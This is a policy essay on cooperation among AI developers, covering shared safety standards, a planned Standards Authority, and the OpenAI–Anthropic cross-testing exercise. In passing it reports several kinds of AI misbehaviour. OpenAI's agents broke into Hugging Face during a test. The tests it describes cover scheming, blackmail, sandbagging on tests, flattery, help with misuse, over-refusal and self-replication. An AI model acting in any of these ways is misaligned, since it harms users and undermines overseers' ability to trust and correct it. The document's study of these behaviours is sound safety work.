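The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) is a recent European example of governments funding rival companies to build one machine. France and Germany launched the programme in 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. They planned a fighter that would fly with drones and share data with other aircraft and equipment over a secure network called the "combat cloud". The estimated cost was about €100 billion.

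France needed an aircraft that could carry its nuclear missile and land on an aircraft carrier, as Defence24's *France buries FCAS and moves alone on Rafale’s successor* explains, but Germany needed neither capability. Both requirements affect the design of the whole aircraft, and the governments started the programme without settling them.

In 2019 the companies agreed that France's Dassault would lead on the fighter and Airbus on the drones and combat cloud. But Airbus represented both Germany and Spain, according to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners*. If the three countries had divided the fighter work equally, Airbus would have done two-thirds of it under Dassault's leadership. Dassault wanted effective control and reportedly asked for 80% of the work, while the German side wanted equal shares, according to Portal Obronny's *Koniec programu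 FCAS. Francja ujawnia plany budowy następcy Rafale*. The two sides also argued about revenue and intellectual property. Antena 3's *Avionul european al viitorului e istorie* cites a German report that Dassault refused to give Airbus patents and sensitive information. Early in 2026 the head of Airbus suggested building two versions, which made the dispute worse.

President Macron and Chancellor Merz agreed in June 2026 to abandon the joint fighter (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*). The governments had committed about €3.4 billion to the first two research phases without getting an airworthy demonstrator (Julien, *The Death of FCAS*). *Germany Kills €100 Billion FCAS Fighter at ILA Berlin* (Tech Times, 2026) puts the cost at €4 billion. Funding the work in phases kept the financial loss to a few per cent of the full budget, but the partners also lost nine years.

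Both governments blamed the companies, according to Cameroon Intelligence Report's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet programme*. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, repeated this on 9 November but also said the founders had paid too little attention to organisation and contracts. Julien, a strongly critical newsletter writer, accuses Germany and Airbus of preparing a replacement beforehand. The companies failed to agree, but the governments are at least as responsible because they ordered one aircraft for two different jobs.

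France is now developing its own fighter, which it wants in conventional service by 2040. Dassault's chief executive thinks this could cost less than €50 billion, according to UA.News' *France to independently develop Rafale successor after FCAS closure*. France will define the aircraft first and may accept partners later. Germany is considering a project led by Airbus or an application to join the fighter programme of Britain, Italy and Japan, and plans to decide in early 2027. Those three countries would have to consent to Germany joining, and might have to reopen terms that took them years to agree. Work on the combat cloud continues.

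### Which lessons apply to software

Software partners can satisfy two governments more easily than fighter manufacturers, who would need to build two airframes. Each government can take a copy of the same base model and post-train it separately, which costs much less than training two models from the start. Germany could adapt its version for public offices, for example, and France could adapt its own for defence. The part of FCAS that survived is the network that lets different aircraft work together, which suggests that rivals can agree on how to connect their systems even after failing to agree on the systems themselves.

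Sponsors must settle some differences before post-training because they concern the base model itself. One sponsor may need a model small enough for its own chips while another wants the largest possible, or one may forbid training data that another considers essential. Disagreements about control are also worse because model weights can be copied. If one government publishes its copy, the others can no longer keep the model secret, whereas a country that exports its own version of a fighter does not give away its partners' aircraft.

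Rival AI developers would have almost the same dispute over leadership. Dassault feared giving its knowledge to a competitor, and AI developers have the same fear about their training methods. They would also have less time to settle the dispute. An air force can keep flying its old fighters while the partners argue, but a model that was competitive when the argument began may be far behind within a year.

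### What a sponsor must settle first

The sponsors should agree on five things before they pay for a large training run.

1. Specification: each government lists the requirements it will not give up. If these conflict and the partners can't deal with them in post-training, they should share machines and build separate models. They also need a test and a date for each stage, especially if later payments depend on "progress", as Noetra's do.
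2. Lead contractor: one company should have the final word on the base model. The contract should say what it can decide alone, which of its existing methods it must show the others, and what happens if it refuses. Sponsors should also ask about its ties to outside suppliers.
3. Work share: governments cannot all get their money back in contracts. Suppose sponsors contribute €10 billion and spend €6 billion on American chips. A country that paid €2 billion would receive only €800 million of the remaining work if they divided it in proportion to contributions. It is easier to compensate countries with access to the finished model, and to choose contractors by skill.
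4. Voting: a rule of unanimity lets any member block a decision, equal votes can let small contributors outvote the largest, and votes weighted by money can leave small members with little influence. A workable compromise is for governments to vote on the budget, new members and release, while a director decides how to train the model. They should recalculate the votes and the work shares before admitting anyone, as FCAS shows.
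5. Use rights: the agreement should say who gets the weights and who gets only hosted access, whether armed forces may use the model, where members may sell it, and what a departing member keeps. Publishing the weights should require every sponsor's consent, because no later vote can reverse it.

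## Writing a shared safety standard

Partners in a joint project need a common rule for deciding whether a model is safe enough to use, whoever is paying for it. A shared safety standard is a set of tests, safeguards and reporting duties that several companies agree to apply in the same way. Rivals can adopt one without building anything together, and the leading developers are trying to do so. Between September and December 2026 they backed three public declarations, and three of these developers are planning a standards body. But the leading developers have not yet agreed how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to act.

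### What a standard has to settle

A usable standard has seven parts: scope, capability thresholds, test methods, required safeguards, audits, sanctions and a revision process. If one is missing, a company can often follow the standard's wording and still do what it wants.

The scope determines which models the rules cover, and from when. Lawmakers mostly use the amount of computing power used in training, which a developer can estimate before training starts. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a July 2026 essay by Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis, proposes using scores on a set of benchmarks instead. This would cover a small, efficient model that a computing threshold would miss. But nobody would know whether the rules cover a model until it had been tested, so a developer might escape them by not running the tests. The two methods work better together,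 with computing power determining which models must be tested and the scores determining which rules apply.

A shared safety standard should apply from when a developer first lets a model act on computers by itself, because a model can do damage well before release. 李 notes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. The review Hassabis proposes, up to 30 days before release, could come after such damage.

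A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which specified safeguards are required. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry group, lists relative assessments, which compare a new model with an existing one, among the common ways to measure such abilities. If a new model is no better at hacking than one already on sale that has caused no trouble, its developer may not need an expensive study. But the comparison has to be with a fixed model. If each model could be 5% stronger than the last without a full assessment, the model after ten steps would be 63% stronger than the original.

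The test methods matter as much as the threshold. OpenAI notes in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. An agent may work for hours with tools, and its score depends on which tools it has, how long it runs and how much computing power it can use, so the standard has to specify all three. According to the Forum's report, evaluations vary greatly in cost and strength of evidence. A sensible standard would begin with a cheap test and reserve expensive ones for models that come close to the threshold.

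The standard should specify what safeguards must achieve and let each company decide how to design them. This keeps the companies from all relying on the same filter and sharing its faults, and it lets smaller developers look for a cheaper solution.

Auditors who depend on a client for their next contract have a reason to be lenient. The standards body can avoid this by collecting the fees and assigning the auditors itself. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI wants national institutes to develop shared methods and recognise trusted evidence, which could spare developers from repeating the same test in every country.

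Sanctions only work if the company has something to lose. A private body can publish a company's failure to meet the standard, withdraw its certificate or expel it, but usually cannot stop a release. If the body told data centres to refuse service to that company, it would risk an antitrust suit.

The tests will need regular revision. Hassabis suggests updating them perhaps every three months at first and retiring those that no longer distinguish between models. Developers would help write the early tests, but the body should eventually create its own and keep them secret, so that companies cannot train their models to pass. The standard also has to specify whether a new test applies to a model already undergoing the old one.

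### One clause, written twice

A first draft of a clause on cyber capabilities might read:

> Members will test their models for dangerous cyber capabilities before release and apply appropriate safeguards to any model that poses a significant risk.

Suppose a shared standard only requires companies to test a model's hacking ability and apply safeguards. One company could comply by asking its model ten questions about hacking and putting a warning on its website. Another could spend a month having its model attack practice networks, then restrict access to approved customers. An auditor would have no grounds for failing either company.

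The version below can be checked. Its numbers are only illustrations, and engineers would have to set the real ones after trial runs.

> 1. This clause covers every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It applies before the developer first connects the model to the internet or gives an outside customer access, whichever is earlier.
> 2. The standards body assigns a tester. The tester confirms that the test machines cannot reach the internet, then has the model attack 20 practice networks that the developer has not seen, five times each.
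> 3. The developer supplies a version of the model without safeguards. Each attempt may last 24 hours and use the tools listed in Annex A.
> 4. An attempt succeeds if the model takes control of the network and copies out a marked file without human help. The model crosses the threshold if 20 or more of the 100 attempts succeed.
> 5. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer may sell it to the public only with safeguards that pass a second test. Specialists have 200 hours to find ways to bypass the safeguards, and the tester then repeats the 100 attempts using what they found. The safeguards pass if no more than five attempts succeed.
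> 6. The tester reports both results to the standards body within five days. The body publishes them when the model goes on sale. A developer that releases a covered model without passing loses its certificate for one year.
> 7. The standards body replaces at least five of the practice networks every three months.

The second draft replaces "significant risk" with a count of successful attacks, and "appropriate safeguards" with a result the safeguards must achieve. It also names the person who does each job. The developer has to hand over a version without safeguards because a model that refuses to attack a network may still be capable of doing so. Someone who steals the weights can remove the refusals.

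The number of attempts matters because a dangerous model can score below the threshold by chance. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of succeeding on each attempt, independent of the others. With ten attempts and a threshold of two successes, it would stay below the threshold about 15% of the time. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 20, it would do so about 1% of the time.

The clause still has weaknesses. A practice network is simpler than a real company's network, and a model may detect that it is being tested and underperform. A developer could also tune a model to score 19. The body could counter this by ordering more attempts whenever a score falls between 15 and 25. Publishing the results only on the day of sale keeps rivals from learning about an unreleased product, which matters under competition law.

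### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by its members, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In the Forum's first year, the founders and several philanthropists promised more than $10 million for an AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research. Membership is limited to companies that build frontier models and can show a commitment to safety, which excludes the businesses and members of the public who use those models.

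The Forum's main public product is a series of technical reports on how developers carry out their safety work. The report on capability assessments, for example, explains that specialists first do threat modelling, working out how someone might cause harm with a model and estimating how serious it would be. Developers then choose tests that fit those threats. The reports give companies a common vocabulary and save newcomers from inventing every method themselves. Forum members also have an arrangement to share information about risks.

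The Forum cannot make a member adopt any of these methods. It has no inspectors, and it cannot fine a company or delay a release. A company that left would lose some useful contacts but no customers. This design is reasonable for a research club, since engineers may talk more freely when nobody will punish them for what they admit, but it is too weak to stop a race in which one company cuts back on testing to get ahead.

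### The planned Standards Authority

Hassabis proposes that the United States establish a more powerful body, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. Industry would provide most of the money, since the tests need expensive staff and computers. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on tests that bear on national security.

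Developers would submit their models for testing voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were public. Models below the frontier would be exempt. In an emergency, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers, though it would probably need statutory protection from competition law to do so.

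Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, endorsed the idea. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a stronger system, with a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block model releases from the agency's first day. The two proposals differ partly in timing, because Hassabis would also eventually make the tests compulsory. But starting with voluntary tests lets the companies influence them before anyone can use them to keep a product off the market.

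Within three days of the essay, the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations. Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says it failed to win enough support within the administration. 李 adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

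OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Their working name for the body is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

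李 lists four planned functions for the authority: supporting outside testing before a model's release, writing rules for reporting accidents, spelling out how companies should carry out their existing safety promises, and certifying auditors. The third may be the most useful in the short term. Companies have promised a good deal in their own safety frameworks, and a shared interpretation would make it harder for a company to reinterpret its promises when a deadline approaches.

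It is undecided whether the authority would test models itself. The Commerce Department already has a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but some people in the industry think it lacks the expertise and money to examine the newest models (ETV Bharat, *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*, 2026). A second centre could fill that gap. If developers could choose between the two, however, they would have reason to prefer the more lenient one, so they should have to show each centre the other's results.

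Membership is also undecided. The organisers do not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or most open-source developers, but could include them later if their models reached the threshold. Stan reports that nobody has set out what enforcement powers the authority would have. The working group has discussed well-known candidates to lead the authority, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluation organisation METR, is among the possible scientific advisers. Respected leaders and advisers would help the authority's credibility, but the consequences of failing a test would still be undefined.

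One aggregator reported in early October that the authority had launched. Neither the companies nor a major news outlet had confirmed the launch by early December, so the authority is best treated as a plan. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by setting up another organisation.

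### What stands behind FINRA and INPO

The companies cite FINRA as their model. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses professionals and settles disputes. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is another useful comparison. American utilities founded it in 1979, after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

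| | Frontier Model Forum | Planned Standards Authority | FINRA | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Members | Not announced; Hassabis expects mostly industry | Members' fees | Members' fees |
| Who joins | Developers that choose to | Undecided | By law, nearly every broker that deals with the public | Every US nuclear operator |
| Inspection | None | Would certify auditors; its own testing is undecided | Regular examinations and daily market monitoring | A team visits each plant about every two years |
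| Penalties | No fines | Not set out | Fines, suspensions, expulsion and bans on individuals | No fines; a poor rating reaches other chief executives and can raise insurance costs |
| Regulator behind it | None | None at present | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) |

FINRA's penalties work because brokers need its permission to do business, so a firm it expels cannot simply carry on. The SEC supervises FINRA, approves its rules and hears appeals against its decisions. This oversight also protects brokers from unfair treatment by competitors. The planned authority would have no public supervisor, and no law would require developers to join it.

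FINRA's history also shows why scope matters. Its examiners, and those of the organisation it replaced, inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without finding his fraud. He ran the fraud through an investment-advice business, which FINRA maintained was outside its authority. An AI standards body that inspected only products on sale could miss a dangerous model that a company used only internally.

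Regulatory approval can also be too slow. The SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a disputed FINRA rule, while Hassabis wants new AI tests every three months. A public supervisor could approve the thresholds and the procedure for writing tests, then let the standards body replace individual tests without further approval.

INPO relies more on peer pressure. Its inspection teams include staff from other utilities, and chief executives learn how their plants compare. Detailed findings are confidential, which encourages plant workers to admit mistakes but keeps the public from judging whether the system works. Nuclear operators take one another's safety seriously because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Joseph Rees called his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) for that reason.

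Peer pressure was not enough at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania whose management INPO had criticised for years with little effect. The NRC shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board to act, and the company's top executives left the following year. INPO's criticism seems to have had much more effect once the government had closed the plant.

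AI developers share fewer interests than nuclear operators do. In 1979 most American utilities were local monopolies, so they lost no customers by helping each other. OpenAI might gain customers from an accident at Anthropic, unless the accident made people distrust both. This makes the private comparisons used by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) harder to copy, and a regulator that can impose serious penalties more necessary.

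### Who would write the rules

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes that government authorise and supervise private bodies that would certify frontier developers. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

Private bodies can hire specialists at industry salaries and change a test quickly, while a legislature may need years to correct a technical mistake. The legal protection also gives developers a strong incentive to keep their certificates, which the planned authority has not addressed, because a developer that lost its certificate would lose the protection. For example, a developer that expects misuse lawsuits to cost it $200 million a year would accept tests costing $20 million to avoid them.

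But if the developer is immune from those lawsuits, a victim can recover damages only from the person who misused the model, who may be penniless or impossible to find. Competing certifiers might also attract clients by being lenient. Ball relies on the government to discipline negligent certifiers, so his argument supports a system like FINRA much better than it supports an authority without public oversight.

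Critics worry that the leading companies would write rules that hurt smaller ones, whether or not they meant to. If a full round of tests cost $5 million, a developer with $20 billion in sales would spend 0.025% of its revenue on it, while one with $50 million would spend 10%. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most start-ups. But a start-up would lose its exemption once its model caught up with those of the leading companies, which is when they would most want to slow it down.

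Developers who publish their weights cannot withdraw copies that other people have downloaded, check who is using them or stop users from removing the safeguards. A standard that required any of these would exclude open-weight models, even harmless ones. But if a model can break into company networks and anyone can remove its safeguards in an afternoon, publishing the weights is more dangerous than selling access through a filter. A fair rule would use the same capability threshold for every model. Developers could freely publish models below the threshold. For a model above it, the tester would first try to remove the safeguards, as a criminal would, and then apply the limit to the resulting model.

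The plan to leave most open-source developers out of the first round spares them the cost, but it could let the founders settle the main definitions before anyone else has a vote. Hassabis's offer of board seats would help only if those seats came with a vote on the thresholds and were filled before the first standard took effect. The authority could also charge fees in proportion to revenue, publish drafts for comment and let a rejected company appeal to someone outside the industry.

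The rival camp includes the Open Secure AI Alliance and the heads of Meta and Nvidia. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat. Nvidia's Jensen Huang expressed a similar view in September, but days later he said that laboratories unable to make their models safe should shut down, as Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports. Like the founders of the planned authority, both men have commercial interests in the matter. Meta competes with those founders, and Nvidia sells more chips when more companies train models.

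Individual responsibility is attractive because it requires no negotiation and prevents a leader from writing the rules for a rival, but it does not address the collective action problem.

### Three declarations

The same split appears in the documents companies endorsed in late 2026. Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord, under which each company arranges its own controls, but not the Paris call, whose supporters promised to work towards common standards.

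| | White House accord, September | Paris call for AI safety and security, November | Dumfries House Principles, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, with the White House | Six countries, ten companies and four civil-society groups | No formal signatories; Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon took part |
| Duties | Hire external auditors, provide board oversight and set minimum internal controls | Allow independent testing, disclose risks, give early warning of incidents and be able to shut systems down | Share responsibility for foreseeable harms and keep humans in charge of grave decisions |
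| Enforcement | No legal force | No sanctions or timetable announced | None, and no reporting duty |

The White House accord is the easiest of the three to check, because the companies have since agreed to deadlines for hiring auditors and setting up the internal controls. Nairametrics' *Global enterprise AI Firm, AURÄI, Launches to Monitor, Govern, and Certify AI* (2026) also lists board oversight among the commitments. But auditors are only useful if they have something to measure, and unless the companies agree on common controls, six auditors could approve six different levels of safety. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

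The Paris call covers more of what a standard needs. Its supporters agreed to develop and follow common technical standards and to allow some independent testing, according to BetaKit. Libnanews reports that the tests should cover malicious use and loss of control, and that a public directory would collect the non-sensitive results. First reports counted seven companies, but the later list in Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) has ten. These include Mistral AI, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face, which publish or distribute open weights. These three presumably take the promise to shut systems down as applying only to the services they run, since they could not recall a model that others have downloaded.

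OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies to have signed both the White House accord and the Paris call. Google is helping to plan the Standards Authority and signed the accord, but it had not signed the Paris call when BetaKit reported on it. The American and Chinese governments had not signed it by then either. Britain and Japan joined the meeting but did not sign, and Japan's prime minister stressed that countries could take different approaches to supervising models.

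King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, after a meeting with AI companies in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, led the confidential discussions in between. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) explains that the principles are meant to frame human values and limits, not to prescribe a regulatory system. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes their statement that developers and deployers should "share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". An auditor could not apply that sentence without knowing who decides what was foreseeable and how to divide the responsibility.

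Another principle is closer to a testable rule. Freedom Bunker reports that it calls for international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, attacks on critical systems and AI that replicates itself. The red line on self-replication could become a clause like the one drafted above. A tester would put an agent on an isolated network with access to a copy of its own weights, and count how often it started a working copy on a second machine without being told to. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify an AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. Negotiators would have to decide how many such copies to allow, and which government could order the developer to stop if a system exceeded that limit.

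## Testing one another's models and sharing incident reports

Someone has to run a shared standard's tests, and many of the people best able to test a frontier model work for a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic tried testing each other's models in the summer of 2025. They later came close to a contract to do it again, but both have since put more effort into letting in outside assessors who are not competitors.

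### The exchange of summer 2025

In June and early July 2025, each company ran its own internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the scores are out of date, but the exercise is still useful as a trial of the method.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Both companies used an API, as any paying software developer would. Each relaxed some of the safety filters around its models so the other could see how the models themselves behaved. The results therefore did not describe ChatGPT or the Claude app as customers used them.

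OpenAI (2025) ran four families of tests. One checked whether a model keeps following its operator's instructions when a user tries to persuade it not to. Both Claude models and o3 scored perfectly at keeping a password secret. To test jailbreaks, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly below OpenAI's reasoning models and were most vulnerable to questions rephrased as history. But when OpenAI's staff read the responses marked as failures, they concluded that most of the gap came from the automatic grader, which often penalized tactful refusals.

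The Claude models declined to answer factual questions up to 70% of the time when web browsing was switched off. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models but also made up more answers. The last family of tests measured scheming, in which a model takes a forbidden action or lies about what it did. In one scenario, a model could get a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it. OpenAI ran 13 such scenarios 100 times each and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

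Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report Anthropic's side of the exercise in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They had one copy of Claude play a user in about 1,250 long conversations and another copy score the results, mostly blind to which model it was scoring. In most tests o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better, though it wrongly refused requests in about 4% of the extreme scenarios tested, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help with misuse, such as planning an attack, and a direct request was usually enough. All the models except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users.

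Neither company claimed to have ranked the models fairly. OpenAI had developed nearly all its scheming scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models. Anthropic ran most of its tests in software built for Claude, which almost certainly explains why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of conversations. Access was also unequal, since OpenAI could read and quote Claude's written reasoning, while Anthropic had to leave out every test that depended on seeing a model's private reasoning.

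The results also came late. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, before either report appeared, so customers were already moving to a model that Anthropic had not tested. Bowman and colleagues expected exercises of this kind to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and the testers work with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would be easier to expand.

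### The 2026 agreement

On 21 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. The agreement would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models only, with no data kept, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*.

Accounts of The Information's report differ on whether OpenAI and Anthropic were still negotiating. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* both describe a live negotiation. SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* puts the talks in the past, reporting that lawyers worked on the agreement early in the year and that a person who knew about the talks was unsure whether the companies had concluded it before OpenAI's agents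 broke into Hugging Face in July. SBS's account fits better with The Information's original headline, that the two had "neared" a deal. Both companies declined to comment. A news search found no later report of a signature, so the agreement is best treated as unsigned.

Even a signed agreement would not have covered the July breach, because the agents involved were running on an unreleased model. SBS reports that Elon Musk proposed a wider arrangement on 15 September, under which rival developers would review one another's models before release. This would catch faults earlier but increase the antitrust risk.

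### Designing a fair cross-test

The partners should first agree on the exact version of each model to test, since a developer can update a model without changing its public name. They also need to record the instructions each model receives, its tools, its active filters and whether it may reason before answering.

Testing rival models with identical settings can be unfair. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model played a mathematics tutor that had to help a student without giving away the answer. OpenAI's models accept an extra layer of instructions called a developer message, which raised GPT-4.1's score to above 0.75 and o3's to above 0.98, out of 1. OpenAI left it out of the comparison because Claude had no equivalent. That was reasonable, but it made OpenAI's models look weaker than they would be in a well-built product. Partners could run each test twice, once with common settings and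 once with the settings the model's owner recommends, and publish both results.

The companies should agree on the scoring before anyone sees an answer. Suppose two models are each tested on 1,200 disguised requests, and each complies with 24 of them. Model A refuses bluntly, and the grader wrongly marks 1% of its refusals as failures. Model B refuses tactfully, and the grader wrongly marks 5% of its refusals as failures. The published failure rates would be 3% for A and 6.9% for B, though the models are equally safe. To find such errors, people from both companies can re-mark a random sample of answers without knowing which model produced them.

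Testers have to match the number of runs to the fault they are looking for. A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs has about a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without misbehaving. That chance of missing the fault may be acceptable when testing for flattery, but not when testing for sabotage.

OpenAI and Anthropic shared their results with each other before publication to reduce the risk of serious misunderstandings. A contract could formalize this by giving the tested model's owner a right of reply, with perhaps two weeks to correct factual errors and add a response. The owner should be able to ask for more time to fix a dangerous fault and for the removal of details that would help an attacker. But it should not be able to block publication, because if no report appeared, readers could not tell whether the tests had found no problems or the owner had suppressed the results.

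The tester also collects thousands of answers from a rival's model, which are useful training material. The contract should forbid training a model on them, and forbid both companies from quoting the results in advertising. The no-retention rule in the 2026 proposal would help prevent such training, but it would leave the tester without transcripts to prove a finding if the owner disputed it. The partners could deposit the transcripts with a neutral third party and let each company consult them only to settle a dispute.

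### Why a rival might test harder

A contractor hired to test a model may hesitate to embarrass the client that pays it and controls its access to the model. Computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian raised the question of who pays for this work in a CNBC report, reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). A competitor needs no fee, already employs specialists, and may gain customers by finding a fault. It also brings tests that the owner's staff haven't thought of. In 2025, Anthropic's tests covered whistleblowing and odd spiritual conversations, areas that OpenAI called less conventional and found valuable.

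Contractors often get more access to a model than rivals do, though. OpenAI has given outside testers access to early versions of its models, to versions with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, to the model's written reasoning. A skilled rival limited to the public product could miss faults that a less experienced contractor would find with this access.

A rival also has a reason to make the other company look bad, most easily by choosing tests that its own models pass. In 2025, Anthropic's software favoured Claude, but Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known problems, which probably made them harder for Claude. OpenAI likewise aimed its tests mostly at its own models' weaknesses.

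Mutual leniency may be harder to detect than hostility. If two companies test each other's models, both know that a harsh report may bring a harsh one in return. The courteous reports of 2025 could reflect how well the models behaved, politeness between the companies, or some of each. With three companies, a ring in which OpenAI tests Anthropic, Anthropic tests Google, and Google tests OpenAI would reduce the problem, because no company would be testing its own tester. A neutral body could also choose some of the tests.

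### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor whose access inside a company is close to an employee's. Amodei promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators to Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By late November the two companies had announced these arrangements:

| Company | Evaluator | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, a non-profit | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with near-employee access; Anthropic cannot veto findings |
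| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Review the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Narrow access; needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, owned by Accenture | Evaluate models and try to defeat safeguards | Paid by Anthropic; early stage |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Check whether models secretly work against their developers | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
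| OpenAI | METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Judge OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

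METR's arrangement with Anthropic has the strongest terms. METR's staff there have company laptops and offices, and can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined kinds of information from METR's reports, but METR may dispute the removals in public. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing inspectors in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is generous, because a bank cannot choose its inspectors or decide whether to have any.

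OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They have deep access on certain questions, but far less than an employee has. They cannot read OpenAI staff's Slack messages, and they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to meet other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

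Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but this right at least lets it disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A specialist on a six-week assignment probably can't check that, though an employee with a general brief might.

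Several evaluators also have business ties to the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic when Anthropic chose it, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such ties in an open letter. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

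A lack of time can limit an evaluator as much as a lack of access. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave access to two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety non-profits. They had two days at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they used AI agents for much of the analysis, and the agents' work was often incomplete or wrong.

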